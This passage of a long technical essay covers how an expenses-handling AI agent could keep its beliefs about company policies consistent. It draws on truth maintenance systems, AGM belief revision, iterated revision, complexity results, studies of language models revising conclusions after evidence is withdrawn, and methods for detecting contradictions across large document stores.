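Doyle's system marks only one consistent set of statements as believed at a time. This is awkward when the finance department's €160 cap and the travel office's €180 cap are both in force, because the program can work out the consequences of only one cap at a time and has to switch between them. Johan de Kleer, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, met the same difficulty in programs that diagnose faulty circuits. Such a program first assumes that every component works. When the measurements contradict this, it has to compare several explanations of the fault.

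De Kleer's assumption-based system records, for each statement, which combinations of assumptions would make it true, rather than keeping a current set of beliefs. A set of assumptions is called an environment, and an environment that leads to a contradiction is called a nogood. The system ignores each nogood and every larger set that contains it. Each statement has a label that lists the smallest consistent environments from which the statement follows. To find out whether a statement holds under some set of assumptions, the system checks whether that set contains one of the environments in the statement's label.

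Take a claim for a €170 room while the two caps are in dispute. The traveller says that a manager approved an exception, but nobody has confirmed it. There are four assumptions:

- F: the finance department's €160 cap governs.
- T: the travel office's €180 cap governs.
- E: the manager approved an exception.
- N: the manager did not.

The nogoods are {F, T} and {E, N}. The company should pay if the travel office's cap governs or if the exception is real, so "pay the claim" has the label {T}, {E}. It should refuse only if the lower cap governs and there was no exception, so "refuse the claim" has the label {F, N}.

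These labels show the agent that a confirmed exception means payment under either cap, so a quick message to the manager may settle the claim without anybody deciding which department is in charge. If the manager denies the exception, the dispute between the departments matters and the agent has to pass it on. Doyle's system would have picked a cap first, and might never have shown that the choice didn't matter if the exception was confirmed.

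When a conclusion has several reasons that must all hold, the system builds its label by combining theirs. It takes one environment from the label of each reason, merges them, and repeats this for every possible selection:

L = { e₁ ∪ e₂ ∪ … ∪ eₖ : eᵢ in Lᵢ }

It then deletes nogoods and any environment that contains a smaller environment. In an example from Forbus and de Kleer, statement e is labeled with {A, B} and {C}, statement f is labeled with {A} and {D}, and {C, D} is a nogood. For a conclusion that needs both e and f, merging the labels gives {A, B}, {A, B, D}, {A, C} and {C, D}. Since {C, D} is a nogood and {A, B, D} contains {A, B}, only {A, B} and {A, C} remain.

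### Why the labels can explode

The deletions shorten a label only when some of its environments contradict themselves or contain others. Suppose each of n departments has two rival hotel caps, and the choice in one department doesn't affect the others. The statement "every department has a cap" needs one assumption from each pair, so the merging step produces 2ⁿ environments. None contradicts itself, and none contains another, because each has exactly one assumption per department. The label therefore keeps all of them, which means 1,024 entries for ten departments and 1,048,576 for twenty, even though the statement is true whichever caps are chosen.

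Forbus and de Kleer describe the same effect in a problem that has two choices with two options each and one choice with three. The goal's label starts with all 12 combinations, and a contradiction between one option from each of the first two choices removes three of them. They suggest adding the goal after the program has found most of the contradictions, or using a separate procedure that builds the solutions without storing these labels.

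De Kleer and McAllester disagree about how much the worst case matters. De Kleer argues that the system is practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because most combinations are inconsistent and small nogoods rule out many of them at once. He expects exponential growth only in artificial cases or problems that really have 2ⁿ solutions. McAllester replies that even simple rules without loops can easily produce exponential labels, and that the computation required outgrows the computation saved as problems get larger.

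Both points seem right, but a company's documents look more like McAllester's case. The parts of a circuit constrain one another, so contradictions are common and the labels stay short. The answer to a dispute about hotels rarely contradicts the answer to one about rail fares or parental leave, so the label of a conclusion that draws on many policies would collect combinations of answers, few of which could be ruled out.

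Speed also depends on how the agent uses the system. According to Forbus and de Kleer, the simple system has to recompute each time the assumptions change, while de Kleer's does the computation in advance and can then switch between assumptions without doing any more. An agent deciding claims nearly always needs the answer under the rules in force, so the simple system suits it, and de Kleer's is needed only for the few unresolved disputes.

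In de Kleer's system, removing a justification directly can also require restoring old nogoods and rechecking every label. De Kleer avoids this by attaching an extra assumption to any justification that may later fail, and declaring that assumption false if it does. In a document store, almost any source may be replaced, so nearly every justification would need an extra assumption, and each one can make the labels larger.

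### Databases and build systems

Databases and programming tools have used the same principle for decades, on a much larger scale than AI research has. A database can store the result of a query as a view, such as a table of each department's total hotel spending. When somebody enters a new €170 claim, the database finds the views that depend on the claims table and adds €170 to one total, without adding up all the claims again. For views whose rows can depend on other rows of the same view, a standard method called delete and rederive first removes every row that might have lost its support, then puts back those that still have some. Forbus and de Kleer's retraction has the same two phases.

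Build systems do this for software. A program may consist of thousands of source files, which tools convert into intermediate files and then into something a computer can run. Make, a build tool from the 1970s, reads a file in which programmers list, for each output, the inputs it needs and the command that produces it. If an input is newer than its output, Make runs the command again, then rebuilds everything that depends on that output.

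Make compares file modification times, so correcting a typo in a comment triggers as much work as changing the program. An agent that relies on file dates has the same problem with the hotel FAQ. Some newer tools, such as Google's Bazel, compare file contents instead. If the company's agent did this, reissuing Policy B with a new logo and the same €180 cap would leave every finding in place.

These systems are dependable for two reasons. First, people or programs declare the dependencies. A database can read them from the definition of a view, because a query has to name the tables it uses. Second, the same inputs and command produce an equivalent result, so a tool can safely delete an output and rebuild it. But a language model that rewrites a travel summary from the same documents may word it differently or leave out a condition that other notes may have relied on.

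Even build systems fail when the first condition doesn't hold. If a programmer forgets to list an input, Make doesn't rebuild when that input changes, and the program keeps using an outdated part without warning. Programmers who suspect this usually delete all the outputs and build everything again. An agent could clear its memory in the same way, but it might not reach the same correct findings again.

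### Nobody writes the reasons down

A company's documents rarely meet the first condition. Policy B doesn't mention Policy A. The FAQ gives €150 without a source, so an agent will treat it as separate evidence for the cap. When Policy A no longer applies, every conclusion that also lists the FAQ as a reason will stay IN. Doyle's system can break the circular support between the agent's guide and its note because it recorded how each came about, but it has no such record for a page that an employee copied from a policy in 2025.

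A truth maintenance system treats each statement as a symbol without examining its content, so, like the table of current facts, it works only if something recognises when two statements are the same. De Kleer warns that if every new statement gets its own node, even when it repeats an old one, the system loses many of its advantages. The out-list makes recognising matches more important, because the agent withdraws its finding about booking 71 only if it recognises Policy B as "a later policy that covers 12 March".

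The programs that Doyle and de Kleer had in mind could easily record their reasons, because a program that applied a rule to two facts had a record of which rule and which facts it had used. A language model that reads ten passages and writes a verdict may rely on a passage it doesn't cite, cite one that made no difference, or use something it learned in training. Software can log which passages the model received, but that list also includes passages that didn't affect the verdict. If the agent recorded all ten as necessary reasons, it would withdraw a verdict about hotels when one of the passages changed to give a new meal allowance.

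The recorded reasons can therefore be wrong in two ways. If a link is missing, an outdated conclusion survives, and it looks more reliable than an ordinary note because the system still labels it IN. This can lead the agent to refuse a claim that the rules allow. If a link is there that shouldn't be, the agent withdraws a correct conclusion and has to work it out again, which costs time and money. A company should prefer too many links to too few, up to the point where each new document makes the agent withdraw most of what it knows.

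Researchers have begun to build truth maintenance into the memory of language-model agents, but they get the justifications in different ways. The system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract them from conversations, while *PACMI* (2026) takes the links in its benchmark from annotations and leaves deriving them from raw text to future work. Relabelling a correct network has been a solved problem since the 1980s. Whether a company can rely on the method depends on how often a model leaves out a source that mattered, or adds one that didn't, when it records what its own conclusion rests on. Researchers can measure both error rates.

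## Setting rules for rational change (belief revision theory)

A truth maintenance system can withdraw every conclusion that depends on a rejected statement, but something must first choose which statement to reject. Doyle's system chose one without any standard for telling a good choice from a bad one.

Belief revision theorists begin with that standard. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, argues that we must settle what an appropriate change would be before we can know whether an algorithm succeeds. This applies to every method described so far. Yadav's replacement rule did very well on tests in which the latest value was always correct, but it brings back the €150 cap when the FAQ arrives. Each score depends on somebody's view of the right answer, and the theorists try to state that view in general terms.

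Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts them. In Gärdenfors's example, a database contains four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one statement has to go, but removing any of the four would restore consistency. Removing the first also leaves the choice of whether to keep a weaker version, such as "all European swans except this one are white".

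### The AGM framework

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant theory of belief revision in 1985, and researchers call it AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes. That origin makes it more relevant to company policies than its notation makes it look.

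In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a set K that contains all of its own logical consequences. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of those consequences. No real agent works out every consequence of what it believes, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed.

The set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds a statement p and its consequences and removes nothing.
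- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and as much else as necessary to stop p from following, and adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Contraction is the theory's term for withdrawal. Levi showed how to build a revision from the other two operations, with ¬p standing for the opposite of p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

For example, to accept that booking 71 is within the cap, the agent first drops its belief that the booking breaks the cap and then adds the new statement.

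AGM doesn't prescribe a procedure for any of this. It sets out postulates, which are conditions that any rational procedure should meet. There are eight for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The agent accepts whatever follows from its new beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | It accepts the new statement |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It gains nothing beyond what the new statement and its old beliefs imply |
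| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new statement contradicts nothing, it gives up nothing |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | It ends up with no contradictions, unless the new statement contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new statement makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning two things together teaches it no more than learning one and then adding the other |
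| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | It teaches it no less either, if the second thing is compatible with what it believes after the first |

People often break these rules. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, notes that this doesn't refute AGM, because the postulates describe rational change, so a change that breaks them counts as irrational.

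### Why minimal change needs a ranking

The postulates reflect a principle that Gärdenfors calls informational economy. Information is hard to obtain, so an agent should give up as little of it as possible. The obvious way to apply the principle is to find the largest subsets of K that do not imply the rejected statement and keep one of them.

Keeping a largest possible subset of K gives the agent beliefs it has no evidence for. Suppose the agent believes ¬p and then learns p. Let q be any unrelated statement, such as "it rained in Lisbon yesterday". Since K contains ¬p, it also contains the consequences "¬p or q" and "¬p or not q". Together they imply ¬p, so the agent can't keep both, but a largest possible subset always keeps one of them. Once the agent adds p, it must believe q if it kept the first and not q if it kept the second. Because q can be any statement, an agent that learns of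 a new hotel cap ends up with a belief about every question, including whether it rained in Lisbon.

Keeping only what all the largest subsets share discards too much. Both "or" statements disappear, along with every other old belief that the new statement doesn't imply. The AGM solution, partial meet contraction, selects the best of the largest subsets and keeps what those have in common. The three authors proved that a contraction meets the six basic postulates for contraction exactly when it has this form, but they left open which subsets count as best.

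The postulates leave the agent several choices in the hotel example. Suppose that in mid-March the finance department tells the agent, without giving a reason, that booking 71 is within the cap, and that the agent hasn't yet read Policy B. The agent believes that Policy A governs the night of 12 March, that Policy A's cap is €150, and that the room cost €170. If the finance department is right, these three beliefs can't all be true. A later policy may have replaced Policy A, the agent may have misread the figure, or the price may have included breakfast. The agent can give up any one of the beliefs, any two, or all three, and each of these seven outcomes can satisfy all eight postulates.

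The AGM postulates even permit an agent to forget everything it knew whenever a new statement contradicts one of its beliefs, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia. If such an agent learned that booking 71 is within the cap after believing otherwise, it would also forget the parental leave policy.

### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors and Makinson decide which beliefs to give up with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment. One belief is more entrenched than another if the agent should be slower to give it up. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because an agent that gives up q has to give up p as well. Two statements joined by "and" are only as entrenched as the less entrenched one, since giving up either means giving up the combination.

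Given such a ranking, the revision follows from a simple test. The agent keeps an old belief q only if q is more entrenched than the opposite of the new statement, and then adds the new statement:

K ∗ p = {q ∈ K : ¬p < q} + p

In the hotel case, ¬p is the verdict that booking 71 breaks the cap. Only three statements support the verdict, so it is as entrenched as the least entrenched of them. The agent read the price on an invoice and the cap in the policy, but it only inferred that Policy A still governs in March, because it had seen no later policy. If the agent ranks this inference lowest, it gives up the inference and keeps the other two statements, which is the correct repair.

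The problem is then to find the ranking, and Almeida and Casals point out that AGM offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. A company could make a rough version by ranking kinds of sources, with approved policies first, then FAQ pages, then the agent's own notes. The quality of every revision depends on this administrative decision.

### Stated claims and derived ones

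A belief set treats a sentence from an approved policy the same way as a conclusion drawn from it. Many researchers prefer belief bases, which contain only the statements an agent holds independently, not those it merely derives from others. The agent still accepts what follows from the base, but it drops derived claims that lose their support, as in truth maintenance. This suits a document store, where some claims are stated in a document and the rest are inferred.

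Two belief bases can imply the same facts now but different facts after the same update. Suppose one company's Swiss notice sets a cap of €220, while another's sets the cap at €70 above the general cap. With a general cap of €150, both Swiss caps are €220. If the general cap rises to €180, the first stays at €220 and the second becomes €250. A table that stored only €220 for both companies would lose this difference.

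Belief bases also avoid the most disputed AGM postulate, which is called recovery and applies to contraction:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Under the recovery postulate, an agent that removes a belief and later adds it back regains every belief it held before. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source confirms that she had a child, recovery restores the beliefs in both the son and the daughter. Similarly, an agent that discards an unreliable page about a €150 cap and later learns from a reliable source that some cap exists shouldn't go back to believing that the cap is €150.

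Software can remove a conclusion from a base by finding every minimal group of statements that implies it, called a kernel, and deleting at least one statement from each. For "booking 71 breaks the cap", Policy A and the room price form one kernel. If the agent has also read the FAQ and takes its €150 to cover 12 March, the FAQ and the room price form another. Deleting only Policy A leaves the second kernel intact, so the conclusion still follows until the agent also deals with the FAQ. Deleting the room price would remove the conclusion in one step, but the price is correct, so the smallest deletion isn't always the right one.

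Bases also handle unresolved conflicts better. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so AGM has only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every statement. An agent with a base can hold both the finance department's €160 and the travel office's €180 and still distinguish that conflict from one over rail fares.

### One change after another

AGM covers a single change. The agent then needs a new ranking before it can make the next change, and the eight postulates don't limit how that ranking relates to the old one. An agent could therefore follow the postulates at each step and still handle a series of documents erratically.

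Two common methods differ in how far they raise a new statement in the ranking. *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change*, by Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues, describes both in terms of ranked possibilities. Suppose the agent thinks it most plausible that no country has its own hotel cap, less plausible that exactly one does, and least plausible that two do. It then learns that Japan has one, and later that Norway does too.

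Under natural revision, the agent moves only the most plausible possibility that fits the news, "Japan alone", to the top and leaves the rest in their old order. "Norway alone" still ranks above "both", so when the news about Norway arrives, the agent concludes that only Norway has its own cap and gives up its belief about Japan. Under lexicographic revision, the agent moves every possibility in which Japan has a cap above every possibility in which Japan doesn't. After the news about Norway, it believes that both countries have their own caps, which is what a company would want here.

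Natural revision also satisfies the best-known conditions for repeated change, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997. One of them is that if q contradicts p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. An agent that learns p and then q should end up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only q. That is sensible if q corrects p. If the agent reads Policy B's €180 for April and then the FAQ's €150 for the same month, it has to believe what it would have believed without reading Policy B.

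### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates fits every application. They use "revision" for new information about a world that hasn't changed, and "update" for a change in the world, such as a 5% pay rise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone reports that the object is a book, there is no magazine. If someone reports having since put a book on the table, the magazine may still be there. In both cases, the agent learns that a book is on the table. This contradicts nothing it believed, so under the vacuity postulate it should keep "not both" and rule out the magazine, which is correct only for the first report.

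The hotel cap shows what is at stake for a company. Suppose that instead of issuing Policy B, the finance department had announced that the €150 in Policy A was a misprint for €180. Both announcements replace €150 with €180, but they have different consequences:

| | Misprint corrected (revision) | Policy B issued (update) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for 20 February | €180 | €150 |
| Cap for 12 March | €180 | €180 |
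| Verdict that booking 58 breaks the cap | Withdraw | Keep |
| Verdict that booking 71 breaks the cap | Withdraw | Withdraw |

Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each statement. The cap of €150 on 20 February and the cap of €180 on 12 March are then compatible, and Policy B conflicts only with the belief that Policy A still applies in March. The bitemporal table described earlier can record both a correction, which replaces the value from January 2024 onwards, and a new policy, which replaces it from 1 March.

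The agent still has to know whether a change corrects an error or introduces a new rule. A notice containing "misprint" or "from 1 March" makes this clear. But if somebody just changes 150 to 180 in the file, the agent can't tell from the text. Asking editors to mark each change as a correction or a new rule, with a date, would solve this with little extra work.

The logic doesn't settle whether a correction should apply retroactively. If the misprint had been €180 instead of €150, the company might decide to honour the printed figure for travellers who had relied on it. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo had to add explicit dates to AGM to model retroactive laws. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) concludes that Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

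### The newest statement always wins

The most obvious objection to AGM is the success postulate. An agent that must accept whatever it reads last will accept the FAQ in April. Theorists have developed several alternatives, which they call non-prioritised revision because the newest statement no longer has automatic priority:

| Method | How it works | What happens to the FAQ's €150 |
|---|---|---|
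| Semi-revision | Add the statement, then restore consistency by giving up either it or some older beliefs | The agent rejects it if policies rank above FAQ pages |
| Screened revision | Reject anything that contradicts a protected core of beliefs | The agent rejects it if Policy B is in the core |
| Credibility-limited revision | Accept only statements from a set defined as credible | The agent rejects it if FAQ pages are outside the set |
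| Selective revision | Accept part of the statement | The agent accepts that the cap was €150 in 2025 |

Selective revision gives the best result for the FAQ, because it is accurate about 2025 and might help an auditor. Screened revision could easily backfire, because if the company put Policy A in the protected core without an end date, the agent would reject Policy B for the same reason it rejects the FAQ. Researchers have also studied merging, which treats two sets of beliefs as equals.

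All four methods answer the objection in principle, but somebody still has to define the core, the credible set or the ranking. That mostly requires the information about ownership and scope that records managers want on every document.

### What exact reasoning costs

Software that follows AGM exactly may have to search a huge number of combinations. Just 30 yes-or-no statements can be true or false in more than a billion combinations. Complexity theorists classify problems by their worst cases. For a problem in the class NP, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method always finds one quickly. Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy are probably harder still, and would remain difficult even for a program that could get instant answers to NP questions.

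Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that, for the classical approaches to revision, deciding whether a statement follows from the revised beliefs is among the hardest problems at that second level. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) shows that the same holds for revising logic programs. Update is equally hard under Marianne Winslett's well-known method, but according to *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013), the difficulty drops to the first level if every statement is a simple rule whose conditions lead to one conclusion.

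Sequences of changes require more computation. Eiter and Gottlob (1993) found in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* that hypothetical questions of the form "if p, then if q, would r hold?" are also at the second level. These questions reach PSPACE, a much harder class, when the nested parts can include "not". For sequences of actual revisions, *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) gives a lower complexity, equivalent to answering a number of NP questions that grows moderately with the size of the problem.

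Researchers have found methods that need less computation, some of which still meet every postulate. *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* (Nebel, 1994) starts from a base divided into priority classes. The company ranks only the statements it has written down, and the software derives the full entrenchment ranking from that. The method that needs the least computation keeps classes from the highest priority down for as long as they are together consistent with the new statement, and discards the rest. Finding the cut-off takes about ten NP queries for 1,000 classes.

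This method satisfies all eight postulates, but if a conflict involves one FAQ page, the software discards every FAQ page and everything ranked below them, including correct pages about rail travel. Nebel's method deletes the class that causes the conflict but keeps any lower classes that don't cause one. It also satisfies the postulates but needs more NP questions. Looking for the largest consistent sets, class by class, saves more individual statements, but it is at the second level of difficulty and breaks some of the postulates. The postulates are therefore a poor guide to how much useful knowledge a method saves.

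Worst cases may also be rare. Programs called SAT solvers solve many large NP problems quickly, and Schwind and colleagues used them to repeatedly revise sizeable bases in reasonable time. In their representation, each revision can at most double the number of ranks, so ten revisions could multiply it by up to 1,024. A long-running agent would therefore need to simplify its ranking now and then.

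Dividing the beliefs by topic also helps. The logician Rohit Parikh showed in 1999 that a belief set can be split into parts that share no vocabulary, and that an agent can restrict each change to the parts it concerns. If thirty statements fall into three separate topics of ten, the agent has 3 × 1,024 combinations to check instead of about a billion. The split also prevents a conflict over the hotel cap from erasing the parental leave policy. The complexity results matter mainly for rules that interact in many ways, unlike a hotel cap.

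### Policies written in prose

Prose is a bigger obstacle to applying the theory than computing time. The theory applies to statements in a formal language, but company rules contain phrases such as "reasonable expenses" and "where appropriate". Yadav's extractor often failed on ordinary prose even when it only had to find single values.

Even a perfect translation would leave a difficulty, because policies consist largely of permissions and conditions, such as "If the conference hotel is full, the traveller may exceed the cap." On one natural account, an agent accepts "if p, then q" when it would believe q after revising its beliefs by p. In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that this account conflicts with a set of plausible postulates for revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has yet built an AGM-style operation that researchers generally accept as adequate for conditional sentences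 or for sentences about what may or must happen.

A company can still use the postulates without translating anything by turning them into tests of its existing agent. To test vacuity, it can add a parental leave policy to the index and repeat its questions about hotels. The answers should not change. To test extensionality, it can give one copy of the agent Policy B as written and another copy a paraphrase, then compare their answers. To test superexpansion and subexpansion, it can give one copy Policy B and a compatible notice together, give another copy the same documents one at a time, and compare their answers.

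These tests compare two runs of the same agent, so nobody has to write out the right answers. But an agent that discards too much can still satisfy the postulates, so the company also needs to check that the agent retains the rail rules after Policy B arrives, and that it still finds that booking 58 broke the cap.

### Do language models keep a conclusion that still has support?

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether language models keep a conclusion that has lost one reason but still has another. Two earlier tests removed evidence only where the answer had to change, so a model that always changed its answer would have passed.

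The researchers gave each model some evidence and a question, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked again in the same conversation. In the simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. For example, candidate B has priority and scores 9, while A scores 7 and C scores 5. After the researchers withdraw B's priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In the matching case, B doesn't have the highest score, so the right answer changes.

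The study tested ten open-weight models on this task and three others adapted from existing benchmarks, with 500 base cases per task. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. "Reasoning" means the model wrote a short explanation before its second answer.

| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, reasoning | Should change, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
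| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Tracking a person's location (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The candidate task gives the clearest result, because every model got the first question right and the second requires only comparing three numbers. The models often abandoned the right candidate along with the withdrawn reason. In some written explanations, they treated the loss of priority as disqualifying the candidate and compared only the other two. In AGM terms, the models confused removing a belief with accepting its opposite.

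In the two logic tasks, the right answer after a change is always "Unknown". A model that answers "Unknown" whenever information is withdrawn would do well in those cases, which may explain why FOLIO's 81.3% is higher than the score on the first question. The FOLIO figures also come from only 24 original test cases, which the researchers expanded by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

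Individual models differed widely from the averages. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 17.1% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 91.1% of the time, although both nearly always changed their answer when they should. All ten models are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models would probably do much better on a task this simple. The 28-point gain from a short explanation on the candidate task also suggests this.

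Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence, and to keep the earlier answer if it still had support, raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by only 3.2 points on average. Training them on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But training on the candidate task alone added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks, so the models may have learned the pattern of one task rather than a general habit of rechecking.

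An expenses agent could make the same mistake with the claim that needs a manager's signature for two reasons, the price and the late booking. If the finance department corrects the price, the agent may drop the signature requirement even though the late booking still calls for it. Instead of telling the model to disregard the old price, software could start a new conversation that contains only the evidence still in force. The model then can't misinterpret the withdrawn price, though it can still reason badly from the remaining evidence, as the first-answer scores on the logic tasks show.

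## Can contradictions be found across a large document store?

A person or program must notice that two documents disagree before a page owner can take down the old FAQ or software can close an outdated row. Developers who leave conflicts to the answering model doubt that anyone can find them all in advance, because a large store has too many combinations of documents to check. Their critics reply that the answering model receives only the few passages a search returns. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also cites earlier studies in which coherent false evidence easily swayed models and small changes to a number misled them more reliably than implausible changes did.

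### Too many pairs to read

A store of n chunks contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand chunks make about 500,000 pairs and a million make about 5 × 10¹¹. If a model could judge a pair for a hundredth of a cent, checking every pair in the million-chunk store would cost about $50 million, and each new chunk would add another million pairs.

*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) compares finding contradictions with ordinary search. A program has to check each of 100 documents once to find out when Ralph Lauren was founded, but it may have to check all 4,950 pairs of documents to find every contradiction among them.

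A model could instead read the whole store at once, but accuracy falls quickly as the text grows. Singhal and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks with collections of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the ten tasks where the number of checks grows at least as fast as the square of the collection's size, its average score fell from 0.85 on the smallest collections to 0.51 on the largest. On the other twelve, it fell from 0.91 to 0.79. Larger models would do better, but a million chunks come to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than the largest collections tested.

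Reading everything at once can also produce too many false alarms. Sami and colleagues gave two larger models one complete policy at a time and asked them to find contradictions within it. The models found over 90% of the contradictions the researchers planted, but at least 86% of their alarms were false.

### Narrowing the candidates

Practical methods therefore work in two steps. Software picks out pairs of chunks that might conflict, and a language model then judges only those. The software usually finds the pairs by looking up each chunk's nearest neighbours by embedding similarity, which a vector index can do quickly. If the number of neighbours per chunk is fixed, the number of pairs to judge grows in proportion to the size of the store instead of its square. Sami and colleagues took the 25 nearest neighbours of each of 1,755 clauses in a local government's personnel policies, which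 left about 31,000 distinct pairs out of 1.5 million.

The model can judge a conflicting pair only if the software selects it. In a university's staff rules, the conflicting clause was among the 20 nearest neighbours for 74% of planted contradictions. That figure rose to 98% when a model first added a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers. The same step raised the figure only from 80% to 81% for the local government's policies.

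A second technique worked better there. For each clause, a model writes a statement that would contradict it. From "Employees are not permitted to schedule leave during their final two weeks", it writes a version that permits such leave. The software then ranks every candidate x by its similarity to both the clause c and the invented statement h:

score(x) = 0.5 cos(c, x) + 0.5 cos(h, x)

This raised the local government figure from 81% to 88%.

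These additions are needed because similarity is a poor guide to contradictions, as Yadav found. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) explain in *MOLDCAST* that if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a is close to c. Contradiction doesn't work this way. Two sentences that both put a town's population at 1,200 contradict a third that puts it at 1,400, but they don't contradict each other. In a test built from Wikipedia edits, each query paraphrased one version of a sentence and contradicted the other. Similarity ranked the contradicting version above the paraphrased one for only 1.2% of queries.

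Their alternative trains a model to describe each passage by a set of n slots. For slot i, the number aᵢ shows how far the passage fills the slot, and the list of numbers vᵢ shows what it fills it with. The clash between a query q and a stored passage d is:

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(q) aᵢ(d) |vᵢ(q) − vᵢ(d)|²

The clash is large when both texts fill the same slots with different values. The clash can be rewritten as a single product of two vectors, so an ordinary vector index can search a whole store for passages that are both similar to the query and in conflict with it. The method ranked the contradicting version higher for 39.9% of queries, against 12.1% for the previous best method. It mostly detects that two numbers differ, not by how much, so "about 1,200" and "1,250" look as contradictory as 1,200 and 9,000.

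Narrowing works if the contradiction appears anywhere on the list, so ordinary similarity is often good enough. But copies of one claim can push a conflicting page off the list. Suppose the company's index already holds 40 pages that repeat the €150 cap when the FAQ arrives. The FAQ's 30 nearest neighbours could all agree with it, and the software would never compare it with Policy B.

### Judging the pairs that remain

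Sami and colleagues use a small model to screen the candidates, with instructions to keep any pair that might conflict. A stronger model then reads each surviving pair together with the five clauses before and after each one. The researchers had planted 100 contradictions in the local government policies and 50 in the university rules. With GPT-5.1 as the second model, the results were:

| Stage | Local government: found | Local government: false alarms | University: found | University: false alarms |
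|---|---|---|---|---|
| After screening | 92 | 214 | 50 | 506 |
| Second reading, clauses alone | 81 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| Second reading, with surrounding text | 76 | 5 | 43 | 6 |

The surrounding text helps because policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Giving the model search tools to find more context made it less accurate. The researchers suggest that it used the extra material to explain away real conflicts.

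The second reading was weakest on contradictions between documents, which an organisation is least likely to notice. In the local government policies, the models found 82% to 94% of contradictions within one document but only 55% to 59% of those between two documents.

### Checking documents at upload

The upload check in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* follows the same two steps. For each new chunk, the software retrieves the 30 nearest neighbours and drops those from the same file or with a similarity of 0.55 or less. GPT-4o mini then compares the new chunk with each remaining neighbour and looks for conflicting claims about the same thing, measure and period. If the model finds any, the software holds the chunk back until the user chooses to keep one version, keep both, or write a replacement.

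The researchers built 100 short documents from unrelated passages, then made a second version of each with some answers changed. The check split the 200 documents into 860 chunks, and only 617 pairs reached the model, or 0.72 per chunk. Of these pairs, 221 were real conflicts, and the model caught 78.7% of them. Of the pairs it flagged, 95.1% were real conflicts.

On 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, the model caught 67.4%. It caught 75.2% of the explicit contradictions and 53.6% of those that took some reasoning to see. Only 84.2% of the pairs were similar enough to pass the filter, so the whole system would catch about 59.5%.

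The conflicts the model missed in the test documents were typically between texts that were identical except for one name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. This is a serious weakness for company policies, because a finance department that raises a hotel cap will often reuse the old text and change only the figure.

The check kept most of the altered passages away from the answering model. Of the 500 test questions, 200 concerned a changed answer. The search returned the altered passage for 85% of those 200 without the check and for 18% with it. The share of answers containing the altered value fell from 3.5% to 0.5%.

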